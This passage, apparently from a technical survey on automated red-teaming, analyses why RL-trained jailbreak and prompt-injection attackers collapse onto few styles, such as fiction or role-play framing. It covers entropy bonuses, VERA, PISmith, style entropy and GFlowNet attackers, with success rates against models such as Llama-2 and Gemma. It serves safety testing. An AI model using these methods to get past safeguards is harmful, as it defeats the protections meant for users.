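All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. Run 1 came very close after 16 updates, when the top of its interval was 0.754. By the end of training, near-duplicates had risen from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%, and the spread had fallen for at least 22 of the 25 requests that allowed a comparison.

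In runs 1 and 2, the ratio rose before it declined. In run 1 it rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. In run 3 it started at 1.01 and then fell. A developer who measured variety only early in training could therefore have concluded that it was increasing.

Groups in which every attack succeeded are unlikely to explain much of this narrowing. The target kept learning, so only about 40% of attacks succeeded during the last three updates. The share of groups that carried a learning signal rose from 39% to 89% during training. Variety fell while the attacker was getting plenty of signal, which fits the rich-get-richer explanation better.

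A loss of embedding distance did not always come with a loss of styles. Across the three runs, attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In run 1, they made up 79% of successes at the final update. Run 3 lost about as much embedding distance as run 1, but most of its successes were still divided among four styles, with 32% in the largest. Its attacks may have become more alike within each style, although automated labels are weak evidence of this.

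The experiment used only three random seeds, and all three runs shared the same 26 test requests. Tava also stopped training after seeing the results at update 22, when all three intervals were below 0.75. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The experiment did not use the larger sets of requests reserved for a final test.

Prompt length also complicates the comparison, because longer prompts tend to have smaller embedding distances. By the end, the attackers' prompts were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so the attackers lost variety, but perhaps less than a quarter of it.

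The experiment cannot identify the cause either. It had no run with a frozen target or a different reward, so its results cannot separate the effect of rewarding only success from the effect of training both models together.

### Searching for one prompt at a time

Gradient-guided token search adds a short string of tokens to a request and uses the target's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a chosen reply more likely. It tests the most promising replacements and keeps the best. Because this search is greedy, it may get stuck when no single replacement helps, even if changing several tokens together would.

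Running several searches in parallel does not necessarily solve this. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (Zhang, Jing and Wan, 2024) found that existing searches often explored similar prompts. If a program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts at each step, those prompts may share most of their tokens, and the next round then tries almost the same changes on each.

Searches that depend on a judge's score can also run into long stretches where every score is the same. *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2024) studied a method in which a language model rewrites a prompt after each failure. The judge's score tended to jump from the minimum of 1 to the maximum of 10 in a single step, so earlier scores did not show which rewrites were getting closer.

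Step-by-step optimisation can measure partial progress, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is inherently flawed. Averaging the score over several answers can give a prompt that works once in ten attempts a higher score than one that never works. Token search has a finer measure, the target's probability of giving a particular reply, which can change gradually even while the target continues to refuse.

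To keep parallel searches apart, Zhang and colleagues choose the surviving prompts with a *determinantal point process*, a probability model that favours sets of items that are both good and unlike one another. Each prompt has a quality $q_i$, which is higher when the search judges it closer to success, and each pair has a similarity between 0 and 1. For two prompts with similarity $s$, the probability of keeping both is proportional to

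$$q_1^2q_2^2\,\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=q_1^2q_2^2\,(1-s^2).$$

If all the prompts are of equal quality, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 gets a weight of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. A pair with a similarity of 0.2 gets 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, nearly ten times as much. The similar pair would get the same weight if each of its prompts had about 1.8 times the quality of those in the other pair.

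Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench and used another language model to judge the answers. Adding the determinantal step to an otherwise identical search raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 43.1% to 44.8% on Vicuna-7B, both 2023 models. These gains are small, and the success rate does not measure how varied the attacks are. The program ends by selecting only the best-scoring prompt for each request, so variety helps the search but the tester does not get a varied set of attacks.

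## What does adding entropy to the attacker's objective change?

An entropy term rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts, so always writing the same prompt is no longer the best policy. Under the best policy, a prompt's probability rises smoothly with its reward. The added variety can still be shallow, because entropy measures the spread over wordings, and most of the successful wordings may belong to one attack style.

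### The ideal policy

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's entropy to the expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)+\alpha H(\pi).$$

The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much reward the attacker should give up in exchange for spread. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is defined as before, but with natural logarithms, which only rescales $\alpha$. It is the entropy of the attacker's prompts. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) instead look for prompts that maximise the entropy of the target's first answer token, so that the target's answers vary.

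To find the best policy, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

$$R(x)-\alpha\big(\ln\pi(x)+1\big)+\lambda=0.$$

Only $R(x)$ and $\ln\pi(x)$ differ from prompt to prompt, so $R(x)-\alpha\ln\pi(x)$ must come out the same for every prompt. Solving for the probability gives

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{e^{R(x)/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{R(x')/\alpha}.$$

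Dividing the exponentials by the sum $Z$, called the partition function, turns them into probabilities. The quantity $-\alpha\ln\pi(x)$ is larger for rarer prompts, so rarity can make up for a lower reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out these steps for the version with a KL penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches the same kind of solution by rewriting the objective. With entropy alone, the rewritten objective is

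$$\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Training therefore means matching the policy to that whole distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits Ziebart with deriving the form of $\pi^*$ for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in 2010. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

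### Four styles at three temperatures

Suppose an attacker has four styles, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and treat each style for now as a single prompt. The formula gives these ideal policies:

| | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the style with reward 0.9 | 30% | 51% | 88% |
| Share of the style with reward 0.8 | 27% | 31% | 12% |
| Share of the style with reward 0.6 | 22% | 11% | 0.2% |
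| Share of the style with reward 0.5 | 20% | 7% | 0.03% |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Effective number of styles | 3.95 | 3.12 | 1.47 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the best and worst styles satisfy the condition from the derivation, since 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.509 and 0.5 − 0.2 ln 0.069 are both about 1.035. Moving a little probability between them would gain as much in one term of the objective as it lost in the other.

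Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the average reward by only 0.08 but more than halves the effective number of styles. Only the ratio of reward to temperature, $R/\alpha$, matters, so a tester who switched from a judge that scores from 0 to 1 to one that scores from 0 to 10 would need to multiply the temperature by ten to keep the same spread.

Styles with equal rewards get equal shares at every temperature, which maximising success alone does not ensure.

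*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy under an entropy term gives every option some probability, and that the same holds under a KL penalty if the reference model gives every option some probability. It concludes that the trained model cannot collapse. This is a weak guarantee for a tester because the probability can be very small. At a temperature of 0.05, the weakest of the four styles turns up about once in 3,400 prompts, so a run of 1,000 attacks would miss it about three times in four. A trained attacker also may not reach the ideal policy. Sinha and colleagues argue that the expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL or entropy term only opposes this pressure and therefore needs careful tuning.

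### Keeping the entropy and dropping the reference model

A KL penalty leads to a solution of the same form, with each prompt weighted by its probability under the reference model:

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

The entropy version is the special case in which the reference model gives every prompt the same probability. The penalty itself splits into two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

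The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the attacker often writes prompts that the reference model would rarely write. A KL penalty therefore rewards entropy and discourages unusual prompts with the same weight, $\beta$.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) argues for keeping the entropy term and dropping the term that keeps the attacker near its reference model. Staying near the reference model is useful in ordinary alignment training because that model already behaves well. An attacker's reference model is a general-purpose language model with no training in attacks, so staying near it limits the search. The attacker in *PISmith* writes prompt injections, but the argument also applies to jailbreaks.

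Suppose the reference model writes the best of the four styles 1% of the time and the others 9%, 30% and 60%, in order of falling reward. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the ideal attacker uses the best style for only 5% of its prompts and the worst for 38%. Under the entropy term alone, it would use the best style for 51%. Even with $\beta$ at 0.05, it uses the style with reward 0.8 more often than the best one (53% versus 43%).

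The cross-entropy term also keeps the prompts readable, so dropping it can leave the attacker producing mostly gibberish. Suppose the judge gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the temperature is 0.05. A successful prompt is then $e^{20}$, or about 490 million, times as likely as a failing one. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If more than 490 million strings fail for every one that works, the ideal attacker fails most of the time. A reference model removes this problem because it gives gibberish almost no probability.

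Yin and colleagues describe how the drift into gibberish happens in training. Against a strong defence, almost every early attempt fails, so the reward provides very little signal and the entropy term dominates the updates. It flattens the attacker's choice of each token until the text loses its structure. They therefore switch the bonus on only when entropy falls below a cap, which they set at 0.5. They also vary its weight with the average reward $\bar r$ of the current batch:

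$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\quad\text{for }\bar r<\tau,$$

and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ otherwise. With their settings, the weight is 0.01 when nothing succeeds and 0.0055 when a quarter of attempts succeed, and it stays at 0.001 once half of them do.

The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. An attacker trained using standard GRPO with a KL penalty succeeded on 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. Replacing the penalty with the entropy bonus raised this to 57%. Also giving extra weight to rare successes raised it to 87%, but the extra weight without the entropy bonus achieved only 9%. The bonus clearly helped the attacker find attacks that worked, but the comparison does not establish that those attacks were diverse, because it measures only success and the attacker's instructions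 already prescribed one general approach.

The right weight can also change with the task. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports training a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy bonus on two datasets. Entropy fell on mathematics problems but grew out of control on a mix of mathematics and code. The researchers got steadier results by relaxing a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely token.

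### Jailbreaking as inference

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, keep the reference model and arrive at the entropy term from probability theory. They treat jailbreaking as a question about causes: given that the target produced a harmful answer, which prompts are likely to have led to it? Writing $y^*$ for a harmful answer to a chosen request, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x\mid y^*)\propto P(y^*\mid x)\,P(x).$$

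Here $P(y^*\mid x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ succeeds, and the prior $P(x)$ is its probability under the untrained attacker model. The *posterior* $P(x\mid y^*)$ gives every prompt that could have worked a probability proportional to its prior times its chance of success.

Nobody can list all possible prompts, so Lochab and colleagues train an attacker $q$ to approximate the posterior, a technique known as variational inference. The attacker maximises

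$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\underbrace{\ln P(y^*\mid x)}_{\text{success}}+\underbrace{\ln P(x)}_{\text{plausibility}}\;\underbrace{-\ln q(x)}_{\text{entropy}}\Big].$$

The average of $-\ln q(x)$ over the attacker's own prompts is the entropy of $q$. The whole expression is called the *evidence lower bound*, where the evidence is the probability that a prompt drawn from the prior succeeds. The expression never exceeds the logarithm of that probability, and equals it only when $q$ matches the posterior.

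The plausibility and entropy terms together form a KL penalty with a weight of 1, so this is the earlier objective with the logarithm of the success probability as its reward. Under the bound, if two equally plausible prompts succeed 90% and 45% of the time, the ideal attacker writes the better one twice as often as the other. With the raw success rate as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.05, the ideal attacker would write the better one about 8,100 times as often.

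An outside tester cannot calculate $P(y^*\mid x)$ for a commercial model, so the attacker uses a judge's score of the target's answer as an estimate. It learns by REINFORCE, using batches of 32 prompts and a separate training run for each harmful request. On HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours, its success rate averaged 50.5% across eight target models, compared with 40.9% for the strongest competing method. The targets were mostly open models from 2023, and the success rate ranged from 10.8% on Llama-2-7B to 72.0% on Orca-2-7B.

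Lochab and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. The attack success rate was 76.5% with no penalty, 90.0% at a weight of 0.4, 94.0% at 0.8 and 87.5% at 1.2. They attribute the low rate without a penalty to collapse or degenerate prompts, which is plausible, but they recorded only success rates in this test.

Their evidence on variety is that, on 50 behaviours, VERA's prompts had a lower Self-BLEU than those of two methods that mutate human-written templates. Prompts descended from the same templates share wording, so a lower score than theirs is easy to achieve. Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026), in *VERA-V*, extend the method to prompts that combine text and images and report a Self-BLEU of about 0.44. They take this as confirmation that the attacker covers several modes, but Self-BLEU measures word overlap, which cannot show this.

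VERA's training procedure also raises doubt about the entropy term. A run ends as soon as any prompt in a batch succeeds, because Lochab and colleagues found that stopping early kept the attacker from degenerating. This safeguard would be unnecessary if the entropy term prevented collapse by itself. If an easy request produces a success in the first batch, the attacker is never updated, and the variety of its prompts comes entirely from the untrained model. Training does matter on harder requests. The trained attacker achieved 94.0%, compared with 48.5% when the same number of prompts were sampled from an untrained attacker and the best one was kept.

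### Many wordings, few styles

The four-style example treated each style as one prompt. Real styles have many phrasings, and the entropy term counts every one. If style $s$ has $n_s$ phrasings, each with reward $R_s$, its total share under the ideal policy is

$$\text{share}(s)\propto n_s\,e^{R_s/\alpha}=e^{(R_s+\alpha\ln n_s)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose role-play has 1,000 working phrasings and language switching has 10, and all of them earn the same reward. Role-play then accounts for 1,000 of every 1,010 prompts, or 99%. Changing the temperature doesn't change this share, because the rewards are equal.

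An even split between the two styles, which a tester would prefer, would lower the entropy by 2.3 bits compared with the ideal policy. The entropy of the prompts equals the entropy of the style mix plus the average entropy of the phrasings within each style. The ideal policy has 0.08 bits from the style mix and 9.90 from the phrasings, for a total of 9.98. Using each style half the time would give 1 bit from the style mix but only 6.64 from the phrasings, for a total of 7.64.

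In the right-hand side of the formula, having more phrasings has the same effect as a higher reward. Language switching would need a reward $\alpha\ln 100$ higher than role-play's to be generated as often. That difference is 0.23 at a temperature of 0.05 and 0.92 at a temperature of 0.2, which is almost the full range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1. A less effective style can therefore be generated more often. If language switching always worked and role-play worked 80% of the time, role-play would still make up 65% of the prompts at a temperature of 0.05.

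Lowering the temperature reduces this advantage, but it also concentrates the attacker on whichever style scores best. A reference model does not solve the problem either, because each style's share then depends on how often that model generates it.

### Two attempts to preserve entropy in training

Bullwinkel and colleagues most directly tested whether more entropy brings more styles. They trained three single-turn attackers from Qwen2.5-14B to attack GPT-4.1, for 200 steps each. The runs differed only in how they controlled entropy, and all used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1.

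One attacker had no entropy control. Another had an entropy bonus adapted from Yin and colleagues, applied only to the first five tokens of each prompt because the opening tends to determine the attack style. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects on entropy cancel out. OPEFO does this without adding a bonus.

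Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every harmful request in a held-out part of AdvBench:

| | No extra control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance within a request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Token entropy is the attacker's average uncertainty about the next token, measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. The bonus raised it by more than half. Self-BLEU improved clearly and embedding distance slightly, but the success rate fell by about ten points. OPEFO left success and embedding distance almost unchanged because the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates were already close to balanced, so there was little to correct.

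Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks. The attacker with no extra control and the one with OPEFO nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also presented it as part of a documentary, screenplay, training course or consultancy job. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these framings surface variations, since each places the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

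That judgement is somewhat harsh. The experiment did not count styles with a fixed list, and under a list that separated fiction from professional pretexts, the bonus would have added at least one style. The experiment also had only one trained attacker per setting, so the small rise in embedding distance may not be reliable. Even on a generous reading, the attacker's success rate fell by ten points and it gained only a few related scenarios.

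The attacker with no extra control shows most clearly that prompts can vary in wording without varying in style. Its entropy averaged 1.02 nats per token, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens at every step. Over a 100-token prompt, that is equivalent to about $10^{44}$ equally likely prompts, yet almost all of the samples used one framing.

The weight of the entropy bonus varied with the average reward, up to a maximum of 0.1 in the run that produced the figures above. When the maximum was raised to 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the reward, entropy rose sharply and the prompts became incoherent. The workable range was therefore narrow, and within it the attacker still relied on a small number of scenarios.

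Yin and colleagues' bonus greatly increased attack success, whereas the version used by Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced it. The most likely reason is that the attackers had different success rates to begin with. An attacker that almost never succeeds can gain a lot from trying unusual text, while one that already succeeds 84% of the time mostly replaces good prompts with worse ones. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in the type of attack, the models and the strength of the bonus.

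Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse happens at the level of styles. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks may also explain why the target model they trained alongside an attacker remained vulnerable to some unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Entropy over styles

One remedy is to apply entropy to attack styles. Song and colleagues use a language model to label the styles in each attack. In the simplest version, where each attack has one style, an attack of style $k$ receives an extra reward of $-\ln \bar p_k$, where $\bar p_k$ is the share of style $k$ among the effective attacks in its group. The average of this reward over the group is the entropy of the style mix.

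In a group of 16 successful attacks, suppose 15 use role-play and one switches language. Each role-play attack receives −ln(15/16), or about 0.06, and the language-switching attack receives −ln(1/16), or about 2.8. Rewording the role-play attacks would not change these figures. The difference between them also gives the group a learning signal, even though all 16 attacks succeeded.

The actual formula allows for several styles per attack and favours attacks that concentrate on a few of them. Song and colleagues tested the trained attacker on three frontier models, using a different, finer list of styles than in training. The attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful styles as the strongest competing attacker. Their training reward also included two terms for embedding distance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style entropy.

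## How do generative flow networks sample attacks in proportion to their success?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt scores half as well as another, a flow-trained attacker should write it half as often, whereas an attacker that maximises reward would drop it. For text, maximum-entropy learning has the same ideal policy when its reward is the logarithm of the score. In practice, the two methods differ in training, because a GFlowNet can learn from prompts that it now rarely writes. The first flow-trained attacker failed most of the time against target models with safety training until its developers added a second training stage.

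### Building an object step by step

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets and applied them to designing molecules. The reward was a quick computer estimate of how well a molecule would bind to a protein, meant to help choose candidates for slower laboratory tests. Because the estimate could be wrong, it would be a mistake to fill a batch with near-copies of the top-scoring molecule. Jailbreak testers have a similar reason to want variety, because the judges that score attacks also make mistakes.

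The model builds each object through a series of small choices, and only the finished object earns a reward. Bengio and colleagues compare these choices to a network of branching water pipes. A flow equal to the total reward $Z$ enters at the start, and a flow of $R(x)$ leaves at each finished object $x$. If the model chooses each branch with probability proportional to the flow through it, it produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$.

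An attacker model can build a prompt this way, one token at a time. The four attack styles from the previous section have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2.8. Suppose again that each style is a single prompt, and that the two best prompts begin with "Write" and the other two with "Explain". The flow through "Write" is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the attacker should begin with that word 1.7/2.8 = 61% of the time. It should then continue with the best prompt 0.9/1.7 = 53% of the time. Multiplying the two fractions cancels the 1.7, so the best prompt's overall probability is 0.9/2.8, or 32%. The other prompts get 29%, 21% and 18%.

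A real attacker cannot add up the rewards of all the prompts each token could lead to, because there are far too many. It has to learn the right probabilities from the prompts it has scored.

A chemist could assemble the same molecule in several orders, and Bengio and colleagues prove that a method that ignores this will favour molecules that can be built in many ways. Much of the theory of GFlowNets deals with correcting this bias. An attacker that writes from left to right can produce each sequence of tokens in only one way, so it needs no correction.

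### The trajectory balance loss

The first GFlowNets learned by comparing the flow into each intermediate step with the flow out of it. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, found that information about the final reward travelled back slowly through long sequences under this method. They replaced it with a loss computed on the whole sequence at once. For text, the loss on a prompt $x$ is

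$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\left(\log\frac{Z_\theta\,p_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,\qquad p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t} p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt, the product of its probabilities for each token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. $Z_\theta$ is a single number, trained along with the attacker, that estimates the sum of all rewards. The target probability is $R(x)/Z$, so the fraction compares how often the attacker writes the prompt with how often it should. Its logarithm is zero when the two match, positive when the prompt is too common and negative when it is too rare. Squaring makes the loss positive for errors in either direction, and a prompt that is twice as common as it should be has the same loss as one that is half as common as it should be.

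If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z_\theta$. Since probabilities add up to 1, $Z_\theta$ must equal the sum of the rewards over all prompts, so the attacker samples prompts exactly in proportion to their reward. This guarantee requires every reward to be above zero, because the loss uses the logarithm of the reward, and every prompt to have some chance of appearing in training.

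Suppose an attacker has collapsed onto the best of the four prompts, which it writes 97% of the time, and writes each of the others 1% of the time. With the correct total of 2.8, its losses are as follows:

| Reward | Target share | Attacker's share | Loss | Effect of training on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32% | 97% | 1.2 | Makes it less likely |
| 0.8 | 29% | 1% | 11.2 | Makes it more likely |
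| 0.6 | 21% | 1% | 9.4 | Makes it more likely |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1% | 8.3 | Makes it more likely |

A policy-gradient update would narrow the same attacker further. The attacker's average reward is 0.892, so the best prompt is slightly above average and the update makes it more likely. Trajectory balance makes that prompt less likely because the attacker already samples it three times as often as it should.

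### Learning from prompts the attacker rarely writes

The losses on the three rare prompts are roughly seven to nine times the loss on the common one, but the attacker learns nothing from them unless those prompts appear in training. If it trains only on prompts it has just generated, the last of the three appears about once in every hundred prompts. If that prompt's probability had already fallen to one in a million, a run of 5,000 updates with 128 prompts each would have about a 50% chance of never generating it.

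If training used only the best prompt, lowering the learned total $Z_\theta$ from 2.8 to 0.93 would bring the loss on that prompt almost to zero, so training would look finished even though the other three prompts were still rare. Kwon and colleagues blame poor estimates of this total for some of the collapse that still occurs in flow-trained attackers.

Researchers therefore also train on prompts from other sources, which is called *off-policy* training. A common source is a *replay buffer*, a store of earlier prompts and their rewards for reuse in training. Bengio and colleagues prove that the solution is the same wherever the training examples come from, provided they cover all the possibilities. The trajectory balance loss has the same property because it compares each prompt's probability with a fixed target, however the prompt was chosen.

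Policy-gradient methods cannot reuse old prompts so freely, because their gradient is an average over the prompts the attacker would write now. They can correct for this by multiplying each old prompt's contribution by an *importance weight*, the attacker's current probability of writing the prompt divided by the probability of drawing it for training. If a buffer supplied the four prompts equally often, the last one would have a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which would cancel the benefit of replaying it. The best prompt would have a weight of 3.88. Weights over long texts can vary far more and make training erratic.

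Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, measured how much this matters on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The task was to sample diagrams of how five variables might influence one another, in proportion to each diagram's probability given some data. There were about 29,000 possible diagrams. The error measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

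| Training method | Error with five variables |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own samples only | 0.28 |
| Standard variational method, own samples only | 0.31 |
| Standard variational method, off-policy with importance weights | 0.66 |

When the models trained only on their own samples, the choice of loss made little difference. Adding exploratory samples made trajectory balance far more accurate and the variational method worse. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (Vemgal, Lau and Precup, 2023) also reports that replay helped GFlowNets discover more modes in a grid world and in molecule design.

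Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, warn that replaying only old prompts with high rewards can itself cause mode collapse. Their system sometimes favours recent prompts and sometimes selects by reward. Some processors keep writing new prompts while another trains the attacker.

They tested the system on red-teaming, using a small attacker and target both based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Training took 1.7 hours on four processors, compared with 11.9 hours on one processor for an earlier flow-trained attacker. The success rate was similar (94.5% against 96.6%), but the mean embedding distance fell from 0.65 to 0.42. Using 64 processors raised the distance only to 0.49. With larger models, the distance rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35, and the success rate fell from 100% to 98%. Enlarging the replay buffer raised the distance to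 0.37 but lowered the success rate to 95%. Faster search with replay therefore did not reliably produce more varied attacks.

### The same optimum as maximum-entropy learning

For text, sampling in proportion to reward is a special case of the maximum-entropy objective. The ideal policy under that objective gives each prompt a probability proportional to $e^{R(x)/\alpha}$. If we replace the reward with $\log R(x)$ and set the temperature $\alpha$ to 1, this expression becomes $e^{\log R(x)} = R(x)$.

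Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove that the equivalence also holds for objects that can be reached by several routes, once the rewards are corrected for the number of routes. They say this explains why the trajectory balance loss contains a logarithm, which earlier papers had justified only as a way to avoid numerical problems with very large and very small flows.

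Because of this equivalence, GFlowNets share a weakness of the entropy term. They sample a style with many working phrasings more often than an equally effective style with few. GFlowNets can correct for there being several ways to construct the same object, but they treat two wordings of the same idea as different objects.

The designer of an attacker that samples in proportion to reward must still choose how varied its prompts should be, because raising every reward to a power changes how often each prompt is sampled. With the original rewards, the shares of the four prompts range from 32% down to 18%. Raising each reward to the tenth power changes the shares to 75%, 23%, 1.3% and 0.2%. A high power has the same effect as a low temperature.

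Variational inference, the approach behind VERA in the previous section, can also train the attacker toward the same target by reducing the KL divergence between its policy and that target. *GFlowNets and variational inference* proves that, when the attacker learns only from prompts it has just written, trajectory balance gives the same average update up to a constant factor. In that case, the learned $\log Z_\theta$ acts as a baseline that makes the updates less noisy, much as the average reward does in policy-gradient training. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for text, trajectory balance is also equivalent to a version of path consistency learning, a reinforcement-learning method from 2017.

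Without replay or another outside source of prompts, a flow-trained attacker should therefore behave much like an ordinary attacker trained with an entropy term and a logarithmic reward. Any practical advantage must come mainly from being able to train on a wider set of prompts.

### A two-stage attacker

Lee and colleagues were the first to apply GFlowNets to red-teaming. Their attacker was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they first trained briefly on 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. They then trained it to sample in proportion to

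$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log s(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the judge's estimated probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful. The reward has two temperatures. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the preference for prompts that the judge scores highly, and lowering $\gamma$ strengthens the preference for ordinary-sounding text. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 1, and averaged over five answers per prompt.

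Averaging the logarithms strongly favours reliable attacks. Suppose four of a prompt's five answers score 1 and the other scores 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first factor in the prompt's reward is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a prompt whose answers all score 1.

The first stage consisted of 5,000 updates with the trajectory balance loss. Each training prompt was equally likely to come from the replay buffer or to be new. For about half of the new prompts, the researchers raised or lowered the randomness of the attacker's token choices so that it would explore text it would not otherwise write.

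The two temperatures proved hard to balance. Lee and colleagues give three examples of grammatical prompts that have almost equally high judge scores but log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26 under the reference model. With $\gamma$ at 1, the ideal attacker would write the third more than $10^{24}$ times as often as the first. Much of this gap comes from length, because each extra token lowers a prompt's probability and the third prompt is the shortest. Lowering $\beta$ would give the judge's score more weight relative to the reference model, but it would also make the attacker more likely to exploit the judge's errors on strange text.

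The second stage avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues collected the first-stage prompts with a judge score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100 under the reference model. They then returned the attacker to its starting point and trained it to imitate the collected prompts by *maximum likelihood*, which minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(x)$ over the collection. All three example prompts would pass both thresholds, and each would count equally.

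Maximum likelihood also penalises collapse directly, because every collected prompt contributes to the loss, even if the attacker almost never writes it. If the collection contained four prompts, an attacker that wrote one 97% of the time and the others 1% each would have an average loss of 3.5. An attacker that wrote all four equally often would have a loss of 1.4. This stage is fast because it needs no new answers from the target model. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, it took about 2 hours, compared with almost 42 for the first stage.

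In theory, the second stage gives up sampling in proportion to reward, the guarantee that made GFlowNets attractive, because the final attacker imitates a filtered record of the first stage. A prompt that scores 0.71 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. A region that the first stage visited often may also contribute many more prompts than one it visited rarely, and the attacker can reach a mode that the first stage missed only if it happens to generalise to it. This is probably a good trade for a tester, who needs many different working attacks more than exact proportions between them.

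### Results on five target models

Lee and colleagues compared their attacker with four others: one trained only on the initial harmful prompts, one that saw five example attacks and wrote another, one trained with REINFORCE, and one trained with rewards for novelty plus an entropy bonus. The targets were GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Flow training alone produced varied, successful attacks against GPT-2 and Dolly, which lacked the other three targets' refusal training. Its success rate fell sharply against those three safety-tuned models. Lee and colleagues suggest that successes were too rare to provide a steady training signal. The two attackers without reinforcement learning wrote varied prompts that mostly failed, and REINFORCE collapsed onto a single prompt. The novelty-trained attacker succeeded against GPT-2 and Dolly with less variety,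 balanced success and variety moderately well against Llama-3.1, and found no successful attacks against Gemma or Llama-2. Only the two-stage attacker combined success and variety against all five targets.

Gemma-2b-it shows the contrast most clearly. Over five runs of 1,024 prompts each, the average success rates were:

| Attacker | Success rate on Gemma-2b-it |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% |
| Novelty rewards and entropy bonus | 0% |
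| Flow training only | 12% |
| Flow training, then maximum likelihood | 85% |

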